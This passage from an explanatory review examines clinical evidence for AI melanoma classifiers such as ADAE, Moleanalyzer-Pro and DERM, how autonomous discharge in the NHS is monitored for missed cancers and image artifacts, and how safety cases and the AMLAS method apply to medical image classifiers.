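In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) studied ADAE at eight university hospitals that used four different camera setups. Between 2021 and 2023, doctors photographed 1,910 suspicious lesions before removing them, taking six pictures of each from varying angles and positions. The researchers combined ADAE's scores for the six pictures. They used one hospital's lesions to choose a threshold with a sensitivity of at least 85%, then tested ADAE on the 1,571 lesions from the other seven.

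| Result | ADAE | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught, of 653 | 602 (92.2%) | 479 (73.4%) |
| Non-melanomas cleared, of 918 | 618 (67.3%) | 760 (82.8%) |

ADAE identified 123 more melanomas than the dermatologists did, but produced 142 more false positives. The dermatologists' 73.4% sensitivity measures how often they named melanoma as the diagnosis when it was present, which is a stricter test than whether they acted on the lesion. They removed every lesion in the study, including those they thought were probably benign, so the 174 melanomas they did not name were still removed. Some of the dermatologists had not yet completed specialist certification.

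Heinlein and colleagues point out that at least one of ADAE and the dermatologist was right about 623 of the 653 melanomas and 833 of the 918 non-melanomas. No clinic could achieve both figures with a simple rule. If doctors remove every lesion that either one flags as melanoma, they catch the 623 melanomas but leave alone only the 545 non-melanomas that both cleared. That is 21 more melanomas caught and 73 more false alarms than with ADAE alone.

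The program missed a larger share of small melanomas. It detected 55 of the 76 that measured 6 mm or less, compared with 547 of the 577 larger ones. Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma in only 35 of those 76 small lesions.

At one hospital, ADAE's AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.921 for the other six combined, and it flagged 18 of 27 non-melanomas as melanoma. Heinlein and colleagues note that this hospital had older patients and larger, less pigmented lesions. Those differences may explain the drop, but with only 66 lesions from the hospital, it is hard to rule out chance or an effect of how staff took the pictures.

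These studies also show how arbitrary it can be to score a program only on melanoma. In PROVE-AI, ADAE flagged all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, and these counted as false alarms. In Germany, it classified 30 of 49 basal cell carcinomas as not melanoma and was scored correct on those 30. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues excluded Heinlein's ADAE result from their pooled AI figures because Heinlein's team ran the program after collecting the images.

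### Primary care in Sweden and Australia

Family doctors might gain more from such a program than specialists do, since on average they recognise only about half of melanomas with dermoscopy. Papachristou and colleagues (2024) tested Dermalyser, a decision-support app, at 36 primary care centres in Sweden. The app reached an AUC of 0.960, according to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes an early prototype, which was trained on 6,714 images from ISIC's 2020 challenge and returned one of two messages, "Melanoma cannot be excluded" or "No signs of Melanoma". These messages did not distinguish borderline lesions from obvious ones. Pham and colleagues caution that the results from the 36 centres apply to the care pathway and frequency of melanoma there.

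A less favourable result came out in August 2025, a month after the literature search for the 2026 meta-analysis ended. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested Moleanalyzer-Pro at two Australian general practices that specialise in skin cancer. Doctors with more than ten years' experience photographed 373 suspicious lesions and then removed them. They did not see the software's scores during the consultation.

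The program detected 72 of 114 melanomas (63.2%) and wrongly flagged 120 of the 259 other lesions, for a specificity of 53.7%. Its AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. Melanomas made up 31% of all the lesions and 38% of those the program flagged, so a suspicious score raised the probability of melanoma only slightly.

Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images did not suit Australian patients. The melanomas were also early, with three quarters in situ (confined to the top layer of skin) and the rest no more than 1 mm thick. Their early stage cannot be the whole explanation, because the melanomas in PROVE-AI were nearly as early and ADAE still had an AUC of 0.857 there. The Australian doctors may have removed only lesions that were hard to judge, which would leave few easy cases for the program. Moleanalyzer-Pro had caught 88% of melanomas in Canada and 82% in Germany,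 so a buyer could not have predicted the Australian figure from those studies.

### What doctors do after seeing a score

The 2026 meta-analysis included only one result for dermatologists working with AI, which came from Winkler's 2023 study. Twenty-two dermatologists, most with five years' experience or less, assessed 228 moles during skin examinations. They then saw Moleanalyzer-Pro's score and could revise their decisions.

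| Result | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised, of 38 | 32 | 38 |
| Nevi classified as malignant, of 190 | 53 | 31 |
| Nevi marked for removal, of 190 | 104 | 84 |

The meta-analysis gives the sensitivity after seeing the score as 91.9% instead of 100%. This appears to be an error, because 91.9% is the average of the 100% sensitivity and the 83.7% specificity. The study's overall accuracy of 86.4% fits only a sensitivity of 100%.

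To detect all 38 melanomas, the dermatologists had to use the program unusually well. They had missed six on their own and the program had missed seven, so they had to correct all of their own misses without abandoning any correct diagnosis because of a falsely reassuring score. With only 38 melanomas, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 91%. No comparison group reconsidered the same lesions without a score, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for only 55% of the lesions.

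The dermatologists in PROVE-AI were less successful when they changed their minds. After seeing ADAE's score, they said they would skip the biopsy for 175 of the 603 lesions. Four of these were melanomas, all invasive. ADAE had flagged three of the four, so the doctors would have overruled a correct warning in those cases. ADAE failed to flag three melanomas in total, and the doctors would still have biopsied two of them.

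Whether these changes help depends on how bad it is to miss a melanoma. If one missed melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, the net benefit of the doctors' new plans is

171 − 4 × 19 = 95 needless biopsies avoided

or about 16 per 100 lesions. The benefit disappears if a missed melanoma is as bad as 43 needless biopsies. Following ADAE's threshold without any doctor would have given a slightly larger benefit, 190 − 3 × 19 = 133, although one melanoma more or less could easily be chance.

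The doctors ranked lesions by risk more accurately after seeing the scores, with their AUC rising from 0.780 to 0.816. However, their mean estimate of the probability of melanoma rose from 20% to 24%, further from the true figure of 16%. Their decisions were also hypothetical, since every patient had the biopsy regardless, and doctors may be bolder when their answers don't affect the patient's care.

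Heinlein's results suggest that ADAE's score might help most when dermatologists are less confident. When they rated their confidence at 3 out of 5, ADAE's balanced accuracy was 0.767 and theirs was 0.662. When they were fully confident, they did better than ADAE, 0.899 against 0.820. Doctors could therefore consult the program mainly about lesions they are unsure of, but Heinlein's team did not test this.

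Pham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which AI support improved both sensitivity and specificity, with the largest gains among doctors who were not dermatologists. Randomised evidence is scarce. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, from August 2026, lists one randomised trial of AI support for diagnosing skin tumours, by Han and colleagues. Non-expert physicians made the correct diagnosis in 53.9% of cases with AI and 43.8% without it. The trial shows that AI can improve diagnosis, but it does not show that patients had fewer advanced melanomas or needless operations.

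Pham and colleagues describe a 2025 randomised trial of 315 adults at high risk of melanoma that added whole-body photography, repeated dermoscopy and remote specialist review to usual care. The extra imaging led to more biopsies and higher costs, but a similar number of cancers were found over two years. Because the trial tested a whole surveillance programme, it cannot show the effect of a diagnostic score alone.

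### Ink, rulers and image quality

Clinic studies could provide good evidence about artifacts, since staff routinely draw on skin and lay rulers beside moles. In the German study, however, Heinlein and colleagues told dermatologists to keep skin markings and other known artifacts out of the pictures. They also excluded lesions close to tattoos, for privacy reasons. This was reasonable for comparing ADAE with doctors, but the 92.2% sensitivity applies to clean images, and a clinic that circles lesions before photographing them cannot assume the same performance.

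PROVE-AI had no rule against ink or rulers, but a trained technologist took the pictures and the dermatologist chose the most representative one for ADAE to score, so ADAE was unlikely to receive a blurred or badly framed image. The Australian doctors followed a standard protocol, used a dermatoscope made for the program they were testing, and excluded lesions over 40 mm because these did not fit in the camera's field of view. Moleanalyzer-Pro performed poorly there with experienced users, and hurried or untrained staff might get worse results.

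Marchetti and colleagues suggest that their prospective design may have reduced "Clever Hans" bias, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Because all the lesions came from one institution and were awaiting biopsy, a program could not score well by recognising a hospital that supplies mostly benign moles. However, a shortcut that ADAE had learned earlier could still affect its scores. For example, if staff marked lesions for surgery before photographing them, a program that treated ink as a sign of melanoma would keep its high sensitivity but raise many false alarms. ADAE's results in PROVE-AI had this pattern, but large, sun-damaged or otherwise worrying lesions would also produce it.

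Other researchers can test these explanations, because the PROVE-AI images are public in the ISIC Archive. They could label the ink and rulers and check whether these appear more often in the 318 false alarms than in the 190 lesions that ADAE cleared. They could then edit out the ink and rulers and run ADAE again.

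## Monitoring of systems in use

A clinical study covers a set number of patients, but a hospital may use the software for years while its staff, cameras and software versions change. Monitoring matters most when nobody checks the software's answer. In England, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, can now discharge some patients without a dermatologist looking at their images.

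### From referral to discharge

A GP who suspects skin cancer makes an urgent referral, and the patient goes to a photography hub. There, a healthcare assistant or clinical photographer records the medical history and photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a dermoscopic lens. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) lists lesions that DERM should not assess, including those hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, those under nails or on palms and soles, and those already biopsied.

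DERM checks that the picture shows skin and is neither too dark nor too blurred. It then gives the lesion a label, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or benign. If a lesion crosses the threshold for several labels, DERM returns the most serious one, so it can label a lesion "possible melanoma" even when the lesion is probably a harmless keratosis.

Patients whose lesions all come back as benign can leave the urgent pathway. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* says that these patients receive a letter within two weeks with advice on monitoring their skin. An NHS dermatologist reviews all other cases, including those with lesions DERM could not assess, and decides what to do next.

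Many hospitals began with a "second read", in which a dermatologist checks every case that DERM would discharge and can overrule the discharge. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting this way and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how local staff use the system. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read would save a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments.

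In October 2026, the company announced that DERM would go live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). The three-year roll-out covers 9 million people. DERM has a Class III CE mark, the highest European class for medical devices. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, has conditionally recommended it while researchers gather more evidence. The company's announcement gives two estimates of the share of urgent referrals DERM could discharge: up to a third and up to 40%. NHS England expects about 30%.

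### Two software versions in two hospitals

Thomas and colleagues followed 14,500 cases at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Skin Analytics funded the study and took part in its design, its analysis and the decision to publish. Three of the six authors worked for the company and the other three advised it.

In April 2022, the hospitals switched from version A of DERM to version B, which the company expected to clear more benign lesions while still catching the cancers. The table covers lesions with a final diagnosis.

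| Result | Birmingham, A | Birmingham, B | West Suffolk, A | West Suffolk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 133 of 140 | 58 of 58 | 32 of 33 | 18 of 18 |
| Cancers labelled cancer | 722 of 752 | 178 of 180 | 149 of 150 | 68 of 68 |
| Cancers, precancers and atypical nevi referred | 93.4% | 87.4% | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Benign lesions cleared | 49.4% | 73.4% | 40.7% | 70.1% |

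Version B cleared far more benign lesions and referred every confirmed cancer. It labelled two cancers as Bowen's disease, but this label also sends the patient to a dermatologist. However, version B missed more of the lesions in the third row. In Birmingham, the share of these lesions that were not referred rose from 6.6% to 12.6%. Because the hospitals used the versions one after the other, a change in the patients could explain part of the difference. Running both versions on the same stored images would have avoided this problem.

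In a commentary on Thomas and colleagues, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that the share of cases with a recorded skin cancer fell when the version changed, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. If Birmingham's rate had stayed the same, there would have been about 764 cases with a recorded cancer in the second period instead of 382. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

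DERM may have flagged most of those patients, in which case few errors would be missing from the count. But the second reader referred some patients whom DERM would have discharged, and any cancer among them would count as a miss by DERM. According to the commentary, DERM also never assessed 24.7% of the cases, and the study does not break down the reasons. The commentary concludes that the data do not support using the software alone.

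### Later figures and who produced them

NHS England's white paper *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health, analyses 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways. DERM labelled 776 of the 835 melanomas as melanoma, a sensitivity of 92.9%. It referred another 19 under other labels and classified the remaining 40 as benign. DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma was 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who examined patients in person.

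The dermatologists' figure comes from two older studies with a similar melanoma rate. Of their 1,714 lesions, 1,514 came from an American study that included only biopsied lesions. DERM's patients also had many lesions that no one thought worth a biopsy, and these are easier to rule out as cancer. The comparison therefore only weakly supports the statement in Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* that DERM is "independently proven" to match a dermatologist's face-to-face assessment. DERM's sensitivity compares well with the 86.8% that Edge Health calculated for dermatologists from 19 studies, although those studies also involved different patients.

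Skin Analytics' current figures cover December 2023 to November 2025. They appear in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all of whom work for the company. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* compares the results with the company's own targets.

| Cancer | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Company's target |
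|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 97% | 95% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98% | 95% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 98% | 90% |
| All skin cancers | 9,742 | 98% | none given |

A dermatologist gave every lesion in this analysis a second read, but 22.5% of the lesions that DERM assessed had no confirmed outcome. DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. DERM therefore saves work mainly on lesions that dermatologists also find easy.

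These results may not apply to the software that a hospital uses next. The 2026 instructions are for version 5, which can combine dermoscopic images with ordinary photographs. According to the instructions, version 5 found 96.9% of melanomas, a figure based on data that the company holds on file.

### What 99.5% correct means

According to Skin Analytics, DERM has detected over 25,000 cancers in a little over 250,000 assessments, or roughly 100 cancers per 1,000 patients. If DERM finds 98% of them, it misses two. Suppose it discharges 400 of the 1,000 patients, in line with the company's higher estimate. Then 398 of those 400 do not have cancer:

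Negative predictive value = 398 / 400 = 99.5%

This matches the figure in the company's poster. The same two patients are 2% of the people with cancer and 0.5% of the people sent home.

The company estimates that the South East roll-out will free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each one corresponds to a discharged patient, a 0.5% error rate would mean about 135 people a year sent home with a skin cancer. Based on the company's figures, about half would have basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and rarely spreads. Dermatologists would have missed some of these cancers too, so the number of extra missed cancers would be fewer than 135.

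The table shows how the negative predictive value changes with the cancer rate for a program with DERM's reported sensitivity and for one with much lower sensitivity. Both programs clear 44% of patients without cancer, as in the example.

| Cancers per 1,000 patients | Missed at 98% sensitivity | Negative predictive value | Missed at 80% sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
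| 10 | 0.2 | 99.95% | 2 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 99.8% | 10 | 97.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 99.5% | 20 | 95.2% |
| 200 | 4 | 98.9% | 40 | 89.8% |

A program that misses one cancer in five can still be right about 99.5% of the patients it discharges if only 1% of patients have cancer. This percentage, the negative predictive value, would rise if a hospital began referring more people with harmless moles, even if the software had not improved.

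Edge Health suggests a negative predictive value of 99% for melanoma as a safety standard. In Edge Health's data, DERM could have missed 271 of the 835 melanomas, almost a third, and still met that standard. NHS England's white paper acknowledges that the cancer rate affects negative predictive value and recommends tracking sensitivity and specificity as well. But calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many of the discharged patients had cancer.

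### How missed cancers come to light

A second review can catch a mistake within days. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, a dermatologist working with the company reviewed each proposed discharge within 48 hours and overturned 36% to 49% of them, depending on the hospital and version. These reviews uncovered 12 cancers among the 1,561 patients that version A would have discharged.

It found none among the 1,783 patients that version B would have discharged. However, the second reader agreed to discharge 1,049 of those patients without further tests, after seeing their medical histories and the smartphone photographs. A melanoma that looks harmless in a photograph could mislead both the software and the dermatologist.

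Autonomous use removes this check, so Edge Health proposes regular audits in which dermatologists review a sample of 660 lesions that DERM classified as benign, as if the system had flagged them. In the consultancy's simulations, audits every three months took an average of 109 days to detect a fall in negative predictive value from 99.8% to 98%, while audits every six months took 280 days.

Some missed cancers are found when a patient returns with the same lesion. Edge Health identified 24 lesions that patients returned with after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged the patient. They included one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. Patients returned after 16 months on average. Thomas and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the patient returned with it within six months. A longer window catches more misses but also includes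 lesions that became cancerous after the first visit. One hospital planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they had any continuing concerns.

Patients may also go to a different hospital. Registry linkage accounts for this by matching discharged patients against a national register of cancer diagnoses. This can take years, because a cancer enters the register only after the patient notices a change, returns to a doctor and is diagnosed. The company's 2026 poster relies instead on pathology results and dermatologists' diagnoses.

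Better follow-up may come from *REAL-DERM*, a Southampton Clinical Trials Unit study that NHS England commissioned and that is still being set up. Researchers outside the company plan to analyse routine NHS records, including later diagnoses and treatment, from at least 100,000 patients in DERM pathways and 100,000 in pathways without AI. One group will come from hospitals that use DERM autonomously.

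### How many discharges are enough

Finding no missed cancers does not mean that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent discharges is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a hospital follows 600 discharged patients and finds no cancer, the rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 patients with no cancer found, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000. Any cancer found raises the number needed. With two missed cancers among n patients, the upper limit is about 6.3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 6,300 patients.

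Version B made no known errors in 1,783 proposed discharges. This would put the limit at about 0.17% if every patient had received thorough follow-up, but not all did. For sensitivity, n is the number of cancers. Version B missed none of 76 melanomas, so its true miss rate for melanoma could still be as high as about 4%.

There is much less evidence for people with dark skin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions on Fitzpatrick types V and VI, including one basal cell carcinoma and no melanomas. Edge Health had 976 lesions on these skin types and found no missed melanomas, but this is weak evidence about sensitivity if few of the patients had melanoma. NHS England recommends a second read for all patients with black or brown skin during the three years of evidence gathering. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send patients with these skin types to a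 clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them.

The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a study in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between hypothetical AI tools that differed in accuracy, cost and other features. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and especially to GPs. Participants also strongly supported testing on a wide range of skin tones.

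They preferred tools that health professionals use in GP surgeries over tools that patients use alone at home, because they could still talk to a clinician. The study was about primary care, whereas the South East roll-out begins after a GP referral. Patients there will usually have spoken to a GP, but those whom DERM discharges may never discuss the result with a dermatologist.

### What would reveal an artifact failure

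Of the 40 melanomas that DERM classified as benign in Edge Health's data, 23 came from University Hospitals Birmingham, which supplied about a third of the lesions. Birmingham's rate was 2.1 per 1,000 lesions, compared with 0.7 elsewhere. Edge Health could not identify the cause from the available data, but suggests that Birmingham's role as a specialist referral centre may have contributed. Staff there may also have photographed lesions differently, but checking this would require the images.

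According to DERM's instructions, a felt-tip mark, sticker or ruler in the image, or fluid under the lens, could impair its assessment. The automatic checks they describe cover only the type of image, darkness and blur, so an otherwise clear picture of a lesion circled in ink could pass. DERM also uses the whole dermoscopic image, not just the lesion, so marks on the surrounding skin could influence the result.

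Overall accuracy figures can easily hide such a failure. Suppose DERM finds 97% of melanomas in ordinary images but only 50% when there is a sticker beside the lesion, and that 4% of images contain one. Its overall sensitivity is

0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 95.1%

DERM would still meet the company's 95% target while missing half the melanomas in the images with stickers.

To detect errors linked to artifacts such as stickers, the hospital or company would need to store each image with its result, software version, site and device. It would also need to tag the artifacts in each image, which a separate network could do automatically. Analysts could then compare DERM's results for images with and without stickers at the same hospital. If DERM did worse on images with stickers, they could edit the stickers out and repeat the test, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches.

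Tracking results by device is important because performance can vary even with approved equipment. In one of the company's trials, DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 97.5% with one dermoscopic lens and 93.4% with another, both on an iPhone 11. Thomas and colleagues report that a routine audit also found a small number of images mistakenly taken with an unapproved dermatoscope. They kept these images in their analysis.

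Alarms that detect changes in the input images could warn staff of a problem long before biopsy results or repeat referrals do. Suppose a hospital takes 200 images a week and ink normally appears in about four of them (2%). Ten or more inked images would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 100, so a count of ten could trigger an alarm. If a new nurse began circling every lesion in ink, the alarm would go off almost immediately. Similar alarms could track colour, brightness and the share of patients discharged. A sudden rise in discharges deserves as much attention as a fall, because an artifact that makes cancers look benign would increase discharges and make the service appear more efficient.

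Parts of such a system exist. Thomas and colleagues describe a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert that investigates missed cancers, and they recommend a register of problems with thresholds for further investigation. Edge Health reports results by hospital, software version and skin type, and its white paper recommends continued checks for artifacts. However, neither these publications nor the company's 2026 poster reports DERM's accuracy on images with and without particular artifacts or describes automatic alarms for changes in the images. No published monitoring programme for a dermoscopic system appears to do both.

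## Safety cases and audits for medical image classifiers

A hospital may have an accuracy study, an image-editing experiment and a monitoring plan for a skin cancer program and still not know whether the program is safe to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects such evidence to a decision about using the program. In an audit, reviewers look for ways the program could fail.

### From test results to an argument

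According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted them later, also after disasters. In a safety case regime, a regulator sets a safety goal, and the company that builds or runs the system has to show that the system meets it.

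A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a program will very rarely discharge a patient who has melanoma. Its writers break this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. They also state the context, which is the patients, equipment and procedures the claim applies to, and any assumptions they have not checked. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. If the context changes, for example because a hospital buys a new camera, the old test results remain correct but may no longer support the claim.

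A list of test results may include 95% sensitivity without giving any reason to think that is high enough, or that the test images are representative of patients at the clinic where the classifier will be used. A safety case has to address such doubts with more evidence, a narrower claim, or a record that the doubt is unresolved.

Developers often rely on the claim that their program matches dermatologists on a test set. In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (2019), Picardi and Habli described building an assurance case for a program that diagnoses eye disease and refers patients. They saw a need for a reusable argument template that would make developers explain the clinical context as well as report that the program met or exceeded a performance measure.

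By that standard, the comparison with dermatologists is one piece of evidence, but it lacks a safety claim to support. A program that advises a dermatologist and one that discharges patients alone could have the same score, but a missed melanoma is far more dangerous when nobody checks the answer. The developer would also need to show that the labels are correct, that the test images come from patients and cameras similar to those in actual use, and that matching dermatologists is good enough for the task.

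Even when a program and doctors perform equally well, they will probably make different errors, which can lead to different outcomes for patients (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022, *The medical algorithmic audit*). Suppose that dermatologists and a program each miss 10 of 100 melanomas, so both have a sensitivity of 90%. The dermatologists miss small, early tumours, while the program misses all five melanomas that have a sticker beside them, and five others. In a clinic that puts a sticker beside every lesion, the program might miss nearly every melanoma.

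### The six stages of AMLAS

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) extended templates to machine learning in general. The same University of York group then built a full method around such templates, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Developers work through six stages while they build the model, and each stage produces part of the written argument as well as the outputs in the table.

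| Stage | What developers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the machine-learning component, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and evidence that they reflect the original safety needs |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, a log of decisions, and checks of the data |
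| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Results of at least one check for every safety requirement |
| 6. Model deployment | The model installed in the wider system, and test results from realistic scenarios |

Scoping starts with hazards in the whole service. For a cancer screening program, Hawkins and colleagues want developers to record how closely a clinician checks the output and which imaging devices staff may use. Developers also need to set an acceptable level of risk, which can come from the existing service, standards, or the views of experts and users. AMLAS assumes that this earlier safety analysis is correct, so an argument that follows AMLAS correctly can still omit a hazard that nobody identified at the start.

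Developers next turn these needs into numbers. They can't measure a network's safety directly, so they use measures such as sensitivity and how often the diagnosis changes when the lighting changes. AMLAS always requires limits on both performance and robustness (performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data). Developers also have to consider how dangerous each error is. For a self-driving car, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph.

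AMLAS requires data to be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a kidney failure model whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). A dermoscopy dataset with equal numbers of melanomas and nevi would still be unbalanced if most of the images with rulers showed melanomas. AMLAS leaves developers to choose which features to balance, so they have to identify rulers as a relevant feature themselves.

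The number of combinations of conditions to cover quickly becomes unmanageable. For example, a system that reads 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations. Developers can rarely cover them all, so they have to identify the gaps and explain why the system is safe despite them.

AMLAS separates the data into development, internal test and verification sets. The people who gather verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep the details from the developers, who could otherwise fix the model's errors on those particular images without fixing the general weakness. A random fifth of the ISIC Archive would be a poor verification set because it would share the training set's shortcuts.

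During model learning, developers use the internal test set to choose among candidate models and record decisions such as the choice of threshold. Verification then tests the chosen model on the hidden data, or uses mathematical proof where possible. The deployment stage checks whether the model still meets the safety requirements as part of the wider service. After a failure at any stage, developers may have to go back and collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

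AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before use, as most dermoscopic networks do. Paterson and colleagues say it is primarily concerned with these traditional networks, not large language models.

### Using AMLAS in health care

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the existing practices of two health technology manufacturers. One made a program that reads mammograms alongside a radiologist, and the other made a program that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. The researchers went through AMLAS stage by stage with each company in three one-hour online workshops.

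Both companies accepted the method and already produced much of the material it requires, though not always as separate documents. Both largely inferred safety from performance, and neither explicitly traced the model's requirements back to hazards in the wider service. The mammography company said it was difficult to separate better performance from better safety, but recognised that safety depended on how hospitals used the program. The other company required an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives linked to extreme events such as death. Its staff worried that engineers would see safety documentation as extra work that took them away from building models.

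Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS would be useful in health care but needed more guidance. Their evidence shows that two companies found the method workable, but it doesn't show that the method prevented any harm. The review was not fully independent, because three of its six authors worked for health technology companies and another helped create AMLAS.

NHS Digital provided the additional guidance in *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It advises manufacturers to involve health professionals when identifying hazards, before stage 1. One technique it suggests is a structured series of "what if" questions. For example, a nurse in a skin clinic might ask what happens if someone leaves a sticker beside a mole, which an engineer who has never seen the clinic might not consider.

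NHS Digital also lists ways clinicians can help in later stages, such as judging whether the data suit the clinic and whether the installed system works in practice. The list does not include model verification, but in dermoscopy clinicians would be useful there too, because they know which objects appear in real photographs. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, so a manufacturer could add this.

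NHS Digital warns that a model with a high overall score can still be unsafe, because it may fail on rare conditions that barely appear in its data. A manufacturer also should not assume that a hospital's past images are unbiased, because staff, equipment and procedures all leave patterns in them.

The workshops had not settled where AMLAS should address data drift, a change over time in the images a model receives. NHS Digital recommends writing a drift requirement in stage 2 and showing in stage 6 that the system meets it. The manufacturer and the hospital also have to agree on who will monitor the model, who will approve changes and what staff will do if it fails.

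### An illustration: a patch hides a melanoma

The following example shows how the stages fit together. The service and its targets are invented, but the comparison test results come from Nauta and colleagues' coloured-patch experiment.

In one possible failure, a photographer leaves a coloured patch beside a melanoma. The patch lowers the program's melanoma score, so the program classifies the lesion as benign and the patient receives a discharge letter without a dermatologist having seen the image. The hazard is delayed treatment of the melanoma. The system safety requirement is that objects beside a lesion must cause no more than one extra missed melanoma every five years.

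To turn this into a limit for the model, the safety team needs three figures:

Extra misses per year = melanomas per year × share of images with an object × share of correct diagnoses that the object reverses

Assume that the service sees 500 melanomas a year that the model would catch in a clear image, and that 4% of images contain a patch or ruler. If the object reverses the diagnosis in 1% of those images, it causes 500 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.2 extra misses a year, or one every five years. The model's safety requirement is therefore a reversal rate of no more than 1%.

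Under the data requirement, patches and rulers in the training images must be about equally common with every diagnosis. The verification set must contain at least 300 melanomas that pathology has confirmed and that the program catches in clear images. Their images must come from the cameras the clinic uses and from patients who do not appear in the training data. The developers must not see this set.

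The verification team then inserts patches and rulers beside the melanomas, using control edits to check for side effects. The program passes if none of the 300 diagnoses changes to benign. By the rule of three, a pass gives 95% confidence that the true reversal rate is below 1%. The test is demanding because even a program with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22).

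Neither of Nauta's networks would meet the requirement. As a rough guide, if the reversal rates from that experiment applied to this service, the original network would cause about 14 extra misses a year and the one retrained without patches about 7.

A classifier that labeled every lesion suspicious would pass the insertion test, so the safety case also needs a minimum specificity and a separate test of whether rulers cause false alarms.

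In use, a separate program checks each image for patches and rulers before the diagnostic program scores it. If it finds one, staff take another photograph or send the image to a dermatologist. If this check caught 90% of such images, it could reduce the expected misses from 0.2 to 0.02 a year. That calculation assumes that the images it lets through are no more likely to mislead the diagnostic program than the ones it catches, but an unusual sticker might cause both programs to make mistakes.

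The hospital monitors how often objects appear in images, because the calculation assumes a rate of 4%. If a new supplier's stickers appeared in half of all images, the expected number of extra misses without the input check would rise from 0.2 to 2.5 a year, even though the program had not changed. Staff would suspend automatic discharge if objects appeared more often than an agreed limit, or if a discharged patient whose image contained an object turned out to have a melanoma.

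| Claim | Supporting evidence | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the relevant objects | Review by photographers, nurses and dermatologists; records of past errors | Objects or camera effects that nobody suspects |
| The training data do not link these objects to a diagnosis | Counts of each object by diagnosis | Links involving subtle differences in equipment |
| The objects rarely hide a melanoma | Insertion test; pairs of real photographs with and without an object | Other designs and positions; several weak cues acting together |
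| The input check stops most affected images | Test on the clinic's own photographs | Objects that mislead both programs |
| Staff will notice a change and respond | Alarm records; drills with test images | Missed cancers that come to light only years later |

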